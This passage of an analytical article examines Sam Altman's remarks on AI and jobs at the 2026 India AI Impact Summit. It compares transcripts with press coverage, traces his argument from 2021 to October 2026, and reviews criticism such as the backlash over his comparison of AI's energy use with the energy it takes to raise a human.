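# Sam Altman's remarks on AI and jobs at the India AI Impact Summit

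## What Altman said about jobs in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, gave a keynote speech at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He spoke about jobs for about a minute and a half. He said that AI would disrupt current jobs and that it would be "very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways", but that people always find new and better things to do. The same day he gave a reporter a one-sentence answer about jobs, and on 20 February he discussed the subject at more length in a public interview with *The Indian Express*, a national newspaper. Press reports have often combined remarks from these occasions or shortened his quotes, and some of the cuts change his meaning.

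The summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in England, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, reported more than 250,000 registered attendees and at least 20 heads of state and government. They also described a shift in the agenda from the 2023 meeting, which dealt mainly with existential risks from the most advanced AI, to 2026, when an adviser to the Indian government counted data on jobs and labour transitions as part of safety. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a non-binding declaration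 on sharing AI's benefits. Leading AI companies also voluntarily promised to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effect on jobs and skills.

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the AI coding agent Codex, and India is a large market for both. Altman said more than 100 million people there use ChatGPT each week, more than a third of them students. On the day of the keynote, OpenAI also announced a deal with the Tata Group, one of India's biggest conglomerates. Business Today's *India will be one of the biggest markets for AI* (2026) gave the terms. OpenAI becomes the first customer of a data-centre business at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and possibly expanding to a gigawatt. Tata plans to give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, beginning with hundreds of thousands at TCS,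 and TCS intends to use Codex across its software teams. TCS sells software and IT services to other companies, so its staff do much of the kind of work that Codex automates. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in India when Altman spoke about jobs there, though this doesn't make his remarks false.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a computer chip first designed to draw images for video games, which means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Large AI models need that sort of arithmetic too (mostly multiplying big tables of numbers), so companies train and run most of them on GPUs, with many thousands in a single data centre. Altman used the chip to stand for the AI labour that runs on it. The image is fairly apt because the chip can run day and night, and a company that wants more of this labour can buy more chips to help run the same model.

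### The forecast that came before

Altman's keynote lasted just under eight minutes, according to the time-stamped transcript accompanying a Dailymotion video of it. About a minute in, after praising India's progress, he made a forecast that much of the rest of the speech depends on. He said OpenAI believed it might be only a couple of years from "early versions of true superintelligence". If that was right, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. He called this an extraordinary statement and acknowledged that OpenAI could be wrong, but asked the audience to take it seriously.

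He did not define "intellectual capacity" or suggest how to measure it, so nobody can check the forecast at the end of 2028 without first choosing a measure. He said superintelligence could run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me", or do better research than the best scientists, but only "at some point on its development curve". The early versions that he expected within a couple of years might not have these abilities. Angelo (2026) reported the line in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, under a headline stating that AI would "soon" do the chief executive's job better, which is a stronger claim than Altman made. *I love people more* (Webindia123, 2026) reports that by December 2026 he was proposing limits on how much smarter than humans such systems may become, with any further advance depending on stronger safety measures.

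The forecast shows the range of work that Altman had in mind when he warned about jobs. Chief executives and leading scientists are among the most skilled and best-paid workers. If machines can eventually outdo them, the warning extends beyond routine work, and workers cannot treat it simply as advice to get more education. Any work left for people would have to depend on something other than being smarter than machines.

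Between the forecast and the jobs passage, Altman set out three beliefs that he said guide OpenAI: that access to AI should be spread widely, that safety depends on society's resilience as well as on the systems themselves, and that nobody can predict how things will unfold. Under the third, he listed questions that OpenAI does not know how to think about, including whether and when countries will need "new forms of social contracts". That is about as close as Altman came in the keynote to asking what a society owes people who lose their work.

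### The jobs passage, sentence by sentence

Altman began by saying that "if we are right", and if systems keep improving at the present pace, the economics of many things will change. He had introduced his 2028 forecast with the same four words. The remarks about jobs that followed therefore describe what he expected to happen if OpenAI's view of the technology is correct.

Altman began with the good news, saying that many things would get much cheaper and the economy would grow much faster. He said AI was already improving access to good healthcare and education, and that robots would make physical goods cheaper in the coming years as companies automated their supply chains. He added that government policy may be the only limit on falling costs. He gave no argument for this very large claim, and land, energy and raw materials presumably also limit how far costs can fall.

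Altman then turned to "the other side of this coin", saying that AI will be able to handle a growing share of the economy's work, and so "current jobs are going to get disrupted". Wages make up a good part of the price of most goods and services, and an automated supply chain lowers prices largely because fewer people need to be paid for the same output. On this reading, which Altman did not spell out, the cheaper goods and the disrupted jobs have the same cause, and a country cannot easily have the first without some of the second. He also did not say how many jobs he meant, in which occupations, or by when, and "disrupted" could mean either that a job disappears or that its tasks change.

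Altman then said, "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU in many ways." He hedged the claim twice, saying "very hard" rather than impossible and "in many ways" rather than in all ways. It is less clear whether "outwork" means working faster, better or more cheaply. These can differ, since a machine may be quicker than a person at some task and still cost more to run. Fortune (2026) reported that he used the phrase again in March, this time about the balance of power between labour and capital.

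Altman immediately added an exception. He said outworking a GPU would be "easy in some other ways", and his only example was that people seem "hardwired to care about other people" much more than they care about machines. This exception is about people's preference for other people, not their ability to outwork a machine. For that preference to support paid work, customers have to care enough about dealing with a human being to pay for one when a machine would do the task as well or better. That may be true of a nurse or a singer, but it seems much less likely for someone who reconciles invoices for a company on another continent. Altman did not connect the exception to paid work in the keynote.

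Altman said, "We're somewhat less concerned about the long-term future," but didn't say what OpenAI was more concerned about. He probably meant the near future, when old jobs disappear before new ones have spread. If so, he was conceding that OpenAI worries about this transition. But he said nothing more about it, including how long it might last, who would bear the losses, or what anyone should do for those people in the meantime.

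Altman appealed to history, saying that technology always disrupts jobs and that "we always find new and better things to do". He gave no evidence for either claim in the keynote. "Things to do" covers more than jobs, and could include sailing for someone with a private income. It is not obvious from this sentence whether he meant paid work, and the sentences after it make his meaning less clear.

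Altman said that people of 500 years ago would often have found today's jobs silly, like ways for people to entertain themselves or create stress. He said people 500 years from now will hopefully look to us like "impossibly rich people playing games" and searching for ways to pass the time, and that we should all hope they feel much more fulfilled than we do. His argument seems to be that every age misjudges the work of later ages, so our failure to imagine what people will do after AI is poor evidence that they will have nothing to do. This is a fair point, but the comparison skips the five centuries in between, and the next ten years matter more to a forty-year-old worker than life in 2526 does. Altman also presented this future as a hope, saying "hopefully" twice in one sentence, and did not mention what, if anything, these rich people would be paid for.

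Altman said he was confident that people will still want to be useful to each other, express their creativity, gain status and compete. He added that how they spend their days will probably "look very different", but did not elaborate. A little later, he said that a democratic future requires giving people "agency and power" as well as tools and wealth.

### The transcripts and the press versions

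Two full transcripts of the keynote are available. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), from a site run by the Diplo foundation, contains text that is missing from the Dailymotion transcript and makes little sense in context. Near the start, Altman appears to say he is "here to talk to you about the future of AI", where the Dailymotion transcript has only a remark about how much progress there has been. Where he said that no AI lab and no AI system can deliver a good future alone, Digital Watch has "No AI lives in a world where we don't have to worry about safety." It also inserts the phrase "superhuman problem" into his question about a superintelligence aligned with dictators. These additions look like the filler that speech-recognition software tends to produce when it fails to recognize the audio.

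There is little reason to doubt the wording of the jobs passage. The two texts differ in only one sentence, about future people feeling more fulfilled, part of which Digital Watch prints twice. Their agreement isn't conclusive, because they share at least one probable mistake. Both have Altman hoping that our great-great-grandchildren "can stay the same", when the context plainly calls for "say the same". But the Indian news agency ANI quoted most of the passage in its own report, including stumbles that the other two lack, and its wording of the GPU line is identical to theirs.

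ANI's report, which appeared among other places as The Tribune's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026), quotes the GPU line, then has an ellipsis, then quotes the sentence about being less concerned for the long term. The ellipsis replaces two sentences, one saying that outworking a GPU will be easy in some other ways and one about caring for other people. An ellipsis is an honest way to cut a quotation, but these were the only sentences in which Altman named anything that people would keep an advantage in. Without them, he seems to go directly from telling workers that they can hardly compete to telling them not to worry, with history as his only reason. ANI also adds wording in its paraphrase, which has him acknowledging that the future would bring "newer jobs as people transition", though he said neither "newer jobs" nor "as people transition".

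Other outlets reported only one half of the remark. The Core quoted the GPU line as a warning that disruption to employment is inevitable. Gulte's *India’s Summit Clears the Air on ‘AI & Layoffs’ Fear* used the exception to reassure readers, saying that AI will boost human strengths that machines cannot replicate and that empathy will become more valuable. Altman had said only that people seem to care more about people. Gulte also reversed the 500-year comparison, saying that people of the future will think of *us* as impossibly rich. The mistake is understandable, since Altman first said "will look at us" and then corrected himself to "look to us". He meant that future people would look rich to us, because he went on to hope that the same people would feel more fulfilled "than we do today".

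### The answer to a reporter, 19 February

Altman also spoke briefly to reporters on the day of the keynote, as a separate clip on Dailymotion shows. A reporter asked for his stand on "job versus AI", then clarified that AI might cause job losses. "Oh, I mean, it will definitely impact the job market", Altman replied. But he said that people always find new things to do, and that he had "no doubt we will find lots of better ones this time".

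Reuters' *Altman warns of job losses, hails India’s influence at AI summit* (2026) presented the remark with a text saying that AI's expansion "will have an adverse impact" on India's job market. Altman had not said this or warned of job losses. The reporter had used the words "job losses", "adverse" was added in the text, and his answer did not single out India. If anything, the remark is more optimistic than the keynote, because it leaves out the exception for care and the word "somewhat". The words "this time" also make it a claim about AI in particular, whereas in the keynote he had spoken only about what always happens. People who think AI differs from earlier technologies dispute that claim, and Altman gave no argument for it. But this was a hurried reply to a question he had only half heard, so perhaps it should not be given too much weight. In another interview, which Fortune (2026)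 reported the same day, he discussed "AI washing", the practice of blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway, and said he expected the real effect of AI on jobs to become "palpable" within the next few years.

### The Indian Express event, 20 February

The longer discussion took place the next day, when Anant Goenka of the Indian Express Group questioned Altman at an Express Adda, one of the newspaper's live interviews. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* dates the interview to Friday 20 February and puts it on the sidelines of the summit. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, placed it "at the India AI Impact Summit", which makes it easy to confuse with the keynote. The interview is better known for his comparison of the energy that AI uses with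 the energy it takes to raise a human. Altman also had a separate session that Friday with students at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, where, as The Federal's *Sam Altman* reported, he told them that listening to old people is the biggest mistake young people make.

Goenka asked about India in particular, where some 500 million people are under 30 and IT brings in about 8 per cent of GDP. Altman's reply, reported in NDTV's *We'll Find New Things To Do*, was more definite than anything in the keynote: "I think there will be a lot of jobs." He said every technological revolution had caused panic about work disappearing, and new jobs had followed each time.

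Altman cited the Industrial Revolution for support, but reports differ on the lesson he drew from it. In NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, he says people of the time panicked about jobs "and they were shockingly wrong", which means their fear was the mistake. *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview from Stellar Moments, has him saying they were shockingly wrong about what the new jobs would be. NDTV's paraphrase is closer to the second version, as is his next remark, that none of them expected to become the chief executive of an AI company or a YouTube influencer. The difference matters because few would dispute that people failed to foresee new occupations, but whether they were wrong to be afraid depends on what happened to them.

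NE Herald prints two versions of what is evidently the same sentence about the pace of change. In one, Altman says change will be slower than "some people in society" predict, and in the other, slower than some people in the AI industry predict. The industry version is probably right, because it includes a reason (societies have more inertia than technologists expect) and also appears in Stellar Moments. Altman added that the change will eventually be "huge" and that it is useless to pretend otherwise.

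Altman's Express answer is consistent with his keynote prediction of superintelligence within a couple of years if the prediction is about what AI systems will be able to do and the answer is about how quickly employers will reorganise around them. On that reading, the end of 2028 is not a date for the disruption of jobs, and he gave no date for that on either day.

Asked about skills, he said that specific careers are hard to predict, but that some abilities should keep their value: fluency with AI tools, resilience, adaptability, working out what people will want and how to be useful to them, and working well with others. In his keynote, he had described the desire to be useful to other people as a drive that would outlast the change.

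Altman expected people in the IT industry to work "at a higher level of abstraction", as he said they had after every earlier step in programming. Programmers once wrote instructions for the individual operations of a chip. Later languages let them describe more of what they wanted and less of how the machine should do it, and a plain-English request to Codex takes this further. He thought the amount of code and products would rise a lot, and that the world would still need IT "broadly". But output could rise a lot with either more programmers or fewer, depending on whether demand grows faster than each person's productivity, and NDTV doesn't quote him on which would happen.

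Altman is less comfortable on this point in the Stellar Moments summary. Asked which profession was most threatened, he named software engineering, the field he trained in, and said the way he had learned to write software was now close to irrelevant. He named fine art as the least vulnerable, saying that prices for human-made art had risen since AI image generators arrived because people care about who made it. If the summary is accurate, he was supplying the step missing from his keynote, a case in which caring about people leads to paying them.

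## Altman's case that disruption will lead to better work

In New Delhi, Altman said that people always find new and better things to do, but he gave very little argument for it. The argument is in essays he has written and interviews he has given since 2023. He has never set it out formally, but the pieces fit together, and at its strongest it runs roughly as follows:

1. New technology has always ended some kinds of work, and other kinds have always followed.
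2. Human wants have no fixed limit. When something becomes cheap, people want more of it, or they start to want something else.
3. People will keep wanting to be useful to each other, to create, to compete and to gain status, and they care far more about other people than about machines.
4. Nobody can name the jobs of the future in advance, so failing to imagine them is no evidence that they won't exist.

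He concludes from this that AI will end many of today's jobs, but that people will find new work, which will be better in the long run.

History is the most persuasive part of Altman's case, but the argument also needs a reason why the historical pattern should hold for AI. Part of the reason is that human wants are unlimited, since an economy runs out of work only if people run out of things they would pay for. But this doesn't show that people will do the work, because machines might satisfy the new wants as easily as the old ones. The better AI gets, the more the argument depends on people caring about other people, a premise Altman has usually given only a sentence or two.

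The point about imagination is a fair answer to critics who demand a list of future jobs. But it is not a reason to expect new jobs, because people would be just as unable to imagine them if none were coming.

### The argument before New Delhi

Altman had already made much of this case in India, at an *Economic Times* event on 7 June 2023. His interviewer, Satyan Gajwani of the media company Times Internet, asked whether a country where so many people do fairly rote work should be worried. Altman replied that some jobs would go away but "there will be new, better jobs", even if they were "difficult to imagine" (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing’*). His use of "jobs" here suggests that the "things to do" in his keynote include paid work.

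He also applied the claim about wants to software, saying the world had such a "demand overhang" for it that making every developer three times as efficient would not come close to meeting it. If each developer does produce three times as much, employers need a third more developers when customers want four times as much software, but a third fewer when customers want only twice as much. Unlimited wants in general don't determine which outcome a particular trade will see, because people may spend what they save on something else.

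In 2023, when AI was weaker, Altman said it was good at tasks but bad at whole jobs. He compared using it to managing a team of extremely junior developers who could each do one minute of work at a time, and he expected it to progress to ten-minute tasks and then hour-long ones. He also said the speed of the change might make AI different from past disruptions. He said people can "adapt to any amount of labor market change" over two generations, but AI might not take that long, and a very fast change would require a different "socioeconomic contract".

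That December, at a forum in Atlanta, he said he had been "very afraid for a while" that AI would start doing every job, from checkout clerk to doctor. *Sam Altman says he doesn't mind being humanity's lightning rod* (Pringle, 2023) quoted him as saying he now expected AI to be a tool that changes how people do their jobs, as mobile phones and the internet had. He still thought the worse outcome could happen.

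Altman put the historical argument most vividly in *The Intelligence Age*, an essay he published on 23 September 2024. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes its forecast of "a significant change in labor markets". The essay's best-known line is that "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective mocked the suggestion that lamplighters would have been happy to witness their own extinction if only they could have seen the future. The objection has some force, because Altman's example is good evidence that later generations don't miss the job but leaves out what became of a lamplighter who lost it at fifty.

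The jobs passage in the keynote looks like a shortened version of Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. In the essay, Altman writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would call modern jobs fake. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us as well, and has no doubt that they will feel "incredibly important and satisfying to the people doing them". The keynote keeps the essay's reference to games but omits the prediction that people will find future jobs satisfying.

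Altman also states his other premises most fully in this essay. He writes that people will "figure out new things to do and new things to want", and that their expectations will rise as quickly as their capabilities. He calls our concern for other people a "curious" long-term advantage over AI. *Sam Altman says the kid he's expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) had reported a related view that January, that human ability will keep its value but the valuable part won't be "raw, intellectual horsepower". The essay's only historical support is a parenthetical remark about job change after the Industrial Revolution. Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will go, but he expects the world to be getting rich so quickly that it can consider policies that were never possible before.

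He repeated the concession in a podcast that summer, saying that some classes of jobs will "totally go away", but also said that if he were graduating now, he would feel like the luckiest kid in history (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Gen Z are the ‘luckiest’ kids in history*).

Altman used the farmer example again in October 2025, when he spoke to Rowan Cheung, who writes about AI, at OpenAI's developer conference. This time the farmer lived only fifty years ago and would not have believed that the internet would create a billion jobs. Shein (2025), in *Jobs in the Intelligence Era Are ‘Not Real Work’*, presented "not real work" as Altman's own opinion of internet jobs. Altman was more likely describing the farmer's opinion, as in the essay, where he used the comparison to show that the farmer is wrong about how much such jobs matter to the people who do them.

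In December 2025 Altman gave an hour-long interview to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published a post about it on the 18th, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025). The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* quotes him as saying "I am not a jobs doomer" and, after an omission, "you just don't bet against evolutionary biology". He seems to have meant that people evolved drives to be useful and to compete, which a new technology won't remove. That is plausible, but a person's drive to be useful doesn't by itself give an employer a reason to pay them. Altman was less relaxed about timing, and Fore (2025) reported the same month that he had admitted on *The Tonight Show* that the change might be coming uncomfortably fast.

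The phrase "not a long-term jobs doomer" appears in the transcript of Altman's March 2026 statement on jobs, his next important one after the December remark. People often quote the December remark in those words, and Lichtenberg (2026) also dates them to December in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

### What he told investors in March

On 11 March 2026, less than three weeks after the keynote, Altman spoke in Washington at an infrastructure summit held by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. His interviewer asked whether people were thinking about the economic challenges of AI in the right way. Altman said that people had started to, but "I don't think anyone knows what to do", according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. He added that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and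 capital", and that this changes if it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU".

Altman used the GPU line in the keynote to describe what workers can do, but here he uses it to describe how much power they have. He didn't explain how the two are connected, but a familiar argument is that workers can ask for better pay because an employer who loses them loses their output. If the employer can rent computing power that does the same work, the threat to leave is much weaker, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the machines. On this view, the availability of a substitute can limit the pay workers can ask for even if they keep their jobs.

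He had held this view for years. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he wrote that as software takes over more work, "even more power will shift from labor to capital", and that most people will end up worse off than they are today if public policy doesn't adapt. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he wrote that the balance between labor and capital "could easily get messed up". Futurism's *A Warning?* quotes the rest of that sentence, in which he added that early intervention may be needed. In an interview with Axios, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, he credited the point to a "senior Republican" who had told him that capital would have far too much leverage, though he had already made it in his own essays.

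Altman ended the BlackRock session by saying that he was not a long-term jobs doomer and that "we will figure out new things to do". He added that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment", with some "very intense and uncomfortable debates".

This last part fits the keynote well because it makes explicit the short-term worry he only implied in New Delhi. His optimism about the distant future is the same in both.

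The remark about capital and labour is harder to reconcile with this case. If workers lose bargaining power because machines can do their jobs, it isn't clear why they would regain it after the adjustment, when the machines will presumably be even better. New work could appear, as Altman predicts, but pay badly. This doesn't contradict the keynote outright, since he promised better things to do and said nothing about wages. But his claim had sounded unconditional, and if the remark is right, most people will be better off only if somebody changes how the gains are shared, as he had written in 2021. In the keynote he touched on this only when he mentioned new social contracts and giving people power as well as wealth, and he did not connect either to the jobs passage.

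In the keynote, Altman promised a much faster-growing economy, but at BlackRock he said he could imagine a long productivity boom in which life keeps improving while gross domestic product (GDP), as we now measure it, goes "down and down" because everything gets cheaper. Statisticians already adjust GDP for falling prices, so it would fall for this reason only if their adjustments missed much of the gain. Altman did say that we would have to change how we measure productivity.

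The session also included an example of new work, which the keynote had lacked. That morning OpenAI had announced a partnership with North America's building trades unions to train more skilled workers for data centres and power plants. Altman described construction sites with 10,000 people on them and said the shortage of tradespeople was holding back the whole industry. These jobs exist because of AI, and people without degrees can train for them. But in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects robots that build other robots, and in some sense data centres that build other data centres, before very long, so it is unclear how long the jobs will last.

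### From a painful adjustment to a boom in start-ups

Altman sounded more cheerful about the near term on 26 May, when he told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney by video that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as "delighted to be wrong" because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected by then. Altman, who cited no figures, no longer expected the "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about, but he added that the risk he had warned of "still may" come.

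His explanation was again that people care about people. He had let an AI answer some of his messages and sign the replies "Sam's AI", and he concluded that he couldn't hand over that part of his work any time soon. This is rather weak evidence about jobs in general, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want to hear from Altman in particular, while a customer with a billing question mostly wants the bill corrected.

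Other technology executives softened their tone at about the same time. In 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, the economist David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that they may have noticed the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, and may also have realised that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy. Both explanations could apply to Altman. When he spoke in Sydney, OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock-market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars.

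According to the same article, Altman told CNBC that the companies he knows that use AI most aggressively are also hiring the most. This may be true, but growing companies tend to spend more on everything, including software and staff, and his observation leaves out any jobs lost at the competitors they outgrow.

In July, Altman said on the *Relentless* podcast that the promised four-hour work week never arrives and that he doesn't expect AI to change this (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*). After superintelligence, he said, people will be "much busier than we thought", will complain about it, and will secretly be happy. This seems to conflict with the keynote's description of rich people looking for ways to pass the time, but the premises about wants and status can reconcile the two. Status is relative, so one person can gain it only if someone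 else loses it, and no amount of wealth ends the competition. People could therefore stay very busy with things that would look like games to us. It doesn't follow that anyone would pay them for it, or that the competition would leave them better off overall.

Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reported that in August Altman complained that the industry talked too much about extinction and job losses. He said it should talk about personal freedom and the chance to start small businesses. A few days later, in conversation with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 event in North Carolina, he said AI would bring "the greatest boom in entrepreneurship" and small business that the world has ever seen. Altman used to run Y Combinator, which invests in young companies and puts them through an intensive development programme. IANS's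 *AI cuts three months of work to 17 minutes* (2026), published on 2 September, quotes him as saying that Codex could now probably do in 17 minutes what he once expected of a start-up in three months.

Altman argued that many people with good ideas have never been able to raise the money, hire the experts or manage the suppliers, and that AI can now do much of this for them. He gave the example of a man with a struggling laundromat who used an early version of ChatGPT to write his marketing, advise him on contracts and deal with vendors. He said more people could run their own businesses instead of becoming small parts of large corporations.

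This is the most specific account he has given of where new work might come from. It also partly answers the problem he raised at BlackRock, since a business owner depends less on bargaining with an employer. But if a product takes 17 minutes to build, a competitor can copy it in about the same time, and the profit may not last. More companies also need not create many more jobs. At BlackRock, Altman had described Indian founders who were trying to build a "zero person startup", with AI writing the software, answering customers and doing the legal work while the founder went on holiday.

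Altman combined the warning and the advice in an October interview at Stanford's business school. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026), he said AI would do huge numbers of today's tasks "better, cheaper, and faster", which suggests that "outwork" in the keynote covers all three. He said AI would entirely take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them now, but that this would happen more slowly than many expect. He told the students to start something new, because talented people with drive and fresh ideas usually do quite well "when the ground is shaking the most". That is probably good advice for Stanford MBA students, who are also more likely than most people to have savings or family to fall back on.

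Fore adds that Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, the most since records began two decades ago. But an application is only a plan, and some people start businesses because they can't find a job.

### How far his position has moved

Altman's conclusion that disruption will lead to better work in the long run has barely changed since 2023, and neither have his premises about history, human wants and the limits of imagination. He has worried about the speed of change for just as long, though he has never said how fast would be too fast. He now gives more emphasis to his premise about caring for other people, which makes sense if he thinks there are fewer and fewer things machines can't do.

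Altman's account of what AI replaces has changed a great deal. In June 2023, he described AI as doing tasks of about a minute, which left workers with the job of putting the pieces together. By October 2026, he expected it to take over wide swaths of jobs entirely, which would require many workers to find different work.

Altman's view of the near term has gone back and forth, from "painful adjustment" in March to no "jobs apocalypse" in May. The statements are compatible, because the first was about the next few years and the second was mostly about what had happened so far, but each on its own gives a very different impression of what he expects. His warning about capital and labour seems to have changed least. He has made it on and off since 2021, but he left it out of his speech in New Delhi, despite India's large workforce.

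## Why the remarks angered people

Altman's keynote remarks about jobs seem to have angered almost nobody at the time. The Core's *Superintelligence to Diffusion Gap*, an article largely about productivity, mentioned the GPU line, and Gulte found "some solace" in the passage. There is little sign that any union, economist or prominent commentator in India or the United States replied specifically to those sentences. Even ANI's shortened, harsher version doesn't seem to have provoked anyone.

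The passage may have been too vague and gentle to cause offence, and technology executives had been predicting disruption for years. The next day, Altman also gave people something much easier to be angry about. Most of the anger people might now connect with his New Delhi speech was about other things he said between October 2025 and April 2026.

At least one Indian writer criticised the summit's treatment of workers, though she wasn't responding to Altman. In Scroll.in's *Beyond the glitter of the AI summit* (2026), Nandita Haksar, who has written a book about automation and Suzuki workers, complained that almost every speaker at a session on the future of employability told workers to upgrade their skills. She also complained about the lack of discussion of how the new technologies affect the mass of the working class. Indian trade unions had held a nationwide strike four days before the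 summit opened, but they were protesting new labour codes.

### Complaints before the summit

Some workers were angry with Altman before he went to India. In October 2025, he imagined a farmer who would not see internet jobs as real work, and people accused him of dismissing the jobs most at risk from automation, according to TechRadar's *Worried about AI taking your job*.

About two weeks before the keynote, Altman posted that using AI tools had left him feeling useless and sad. Fortune (2026) collected replies to the post. An anonymous headhunter in the technology sector asked how he thought the average white-collar worker would feel when AI took their job. The headhunter had a point, because Altman still ran OpenAI despite feeling useless. Others said he was crying "into a giant pile of money". A food writer described watching her career disappear while AI systems produced "hollow copies"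 of her work, trained on data that companies had taken without consent. Some people were angry instead about OpenAI's plan to retire older models, and some of Altman's peers said they recognised the feeling he had described.

### The energy it takes to "train a human"

The remark that caused an outcry came on 20 February, at the *Indian Express* event. Anant Goenka mentioned claims that a single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone battery charges. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman called it "fair" to raise AI's electricity use and said the world needed to move to nuclear, wind or solar power very quickly. Altman then said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting 20 years of life, all the food a person eats in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Some of the audience laughed.

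Altman then said it would be fairer to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a human uses to answer it. He said AI had "probably" already caught up by that measure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East left this comparison out of its report, along with his remarks about fair concern and clean power. Without them, he seems to be excusing a data centre's electricity use by pointing to the food children eat.

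Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, objected on X that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. He said he worked for a world in which technology does not dominate people's lives, and that it "should quietly recede into the background". Social media users called Altman's comparison "dystopian" and "deeply antisocial and antihuman", according to Gizmodo's *Know What Else Used a Lot of Energy?* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *Absurd Altman, Absent Aravind*, a newsletter writer wanted Altman to "talk less about humans as spreadsheet numbers".

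Matteo Wong, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, made the longest argument against the remark in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), an essay reprinted by Kritik Bakış. He thought Altman had not simply misspoken, because he had said almost the same thing to *Forbes India* at the summit, and Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic, had recently made a similar analogy. Wong wrote that AI executives might really believe their products are comparable to people, which could make it easy for them to treat people and the planet as collateral damage. Or they might say so only to impress investors, which he found deeply misanthropic. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

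Some of the dispute is over numbers. In June 2025 Altman said a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, so on his figure a query uses about 2 per cent of one charge, and the claim that Goenka mentioned is far too high. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses 0.34 watt-hours in about a minute. Altman is therefore probably right about a question that would take a person ten minutes to answer, while Wong is right that the brain uses much less energy for simple ones. But Altman's figure predates OpenAI's newer models, and harder queries use more energy.

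Including the energy used in training doesn't obviously help Altman's argument either. At 2,000 calories a day, 20 years of food contains about 17 megawatt-hours of energy. According to Haksar's article, training a large language model can take more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 60 people get from food by the age of 20. The model can then answer questions from millions of people, so the training energy per answer may still be small. The bigger problem is that people eat whether or not a chatbot answers their questions, so AI's electricity use adds to the energy people consume as food rather than replacing it.

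### Futurism's charge that he has no plan

Altman's GPU line drew a hostile reply in March, when he repeated it at BlackRock's infrastructure summit and said that nobody knew what to do about the balance between labour and capital. In *Sam Altman Admits That AI Is Disrupting the Basic Fabric of Capitalism*, published on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins wrote that Altman keeps up his image as a thoughtful steward partly by "acknowledging painful truths he has no plan of acting on". Wilkins argued that Altman states the problem as though it were a fact of nature, which makes the outcome look inevitable and disclaims his responsibility for it.

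Wilkins listed ways OpenAI could show real concern for workers. It could support sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay and conditions for a whole industry. It could also campaign for a lower cost of living, or give workers a place in its own governance. He said the company had done none of these things and had made "zero commitment to worker welfare".

This last claim goes too far. Wilkins does not mention OpenAI's training partnership with the building trades unions. But his main point still holds, because training electricians to build data centres gives no extra bargaining power to the office workers the data centres may replace. He also left out the end of the session, where Altman predicted a painful adjustment and said that people would find new things to do, so readers of the article would not know that Altman thinks the problem is temporary.

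Altman defended himself by saying, "If there was an easy consensus answer, we'd have done it by now," in remarks that Fortune also reported. He said societies had spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and now had to learn quickly to manage "abundance". Admitting that you don't know what to do is honest, and a confident plan from the head of an AI company might have worried people more. Still, OpenAI doesn't need agreement from the rest of society to change its own governance.

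### The post thanking programmers

The angriest replies about jobs came a few days later, after Altman posted on X on 17 March that he had "so much gratitude to people who wrote extremely complex software character-by-character". He said it was already hard to remember how much effort this had taken, and ended, "Thank you for getting us to this point." SFist's *Sam Altman Posts Tone-Deaf Tweet Thanking Coders for Making Themselves Obsolete* (2026) gives the full text.

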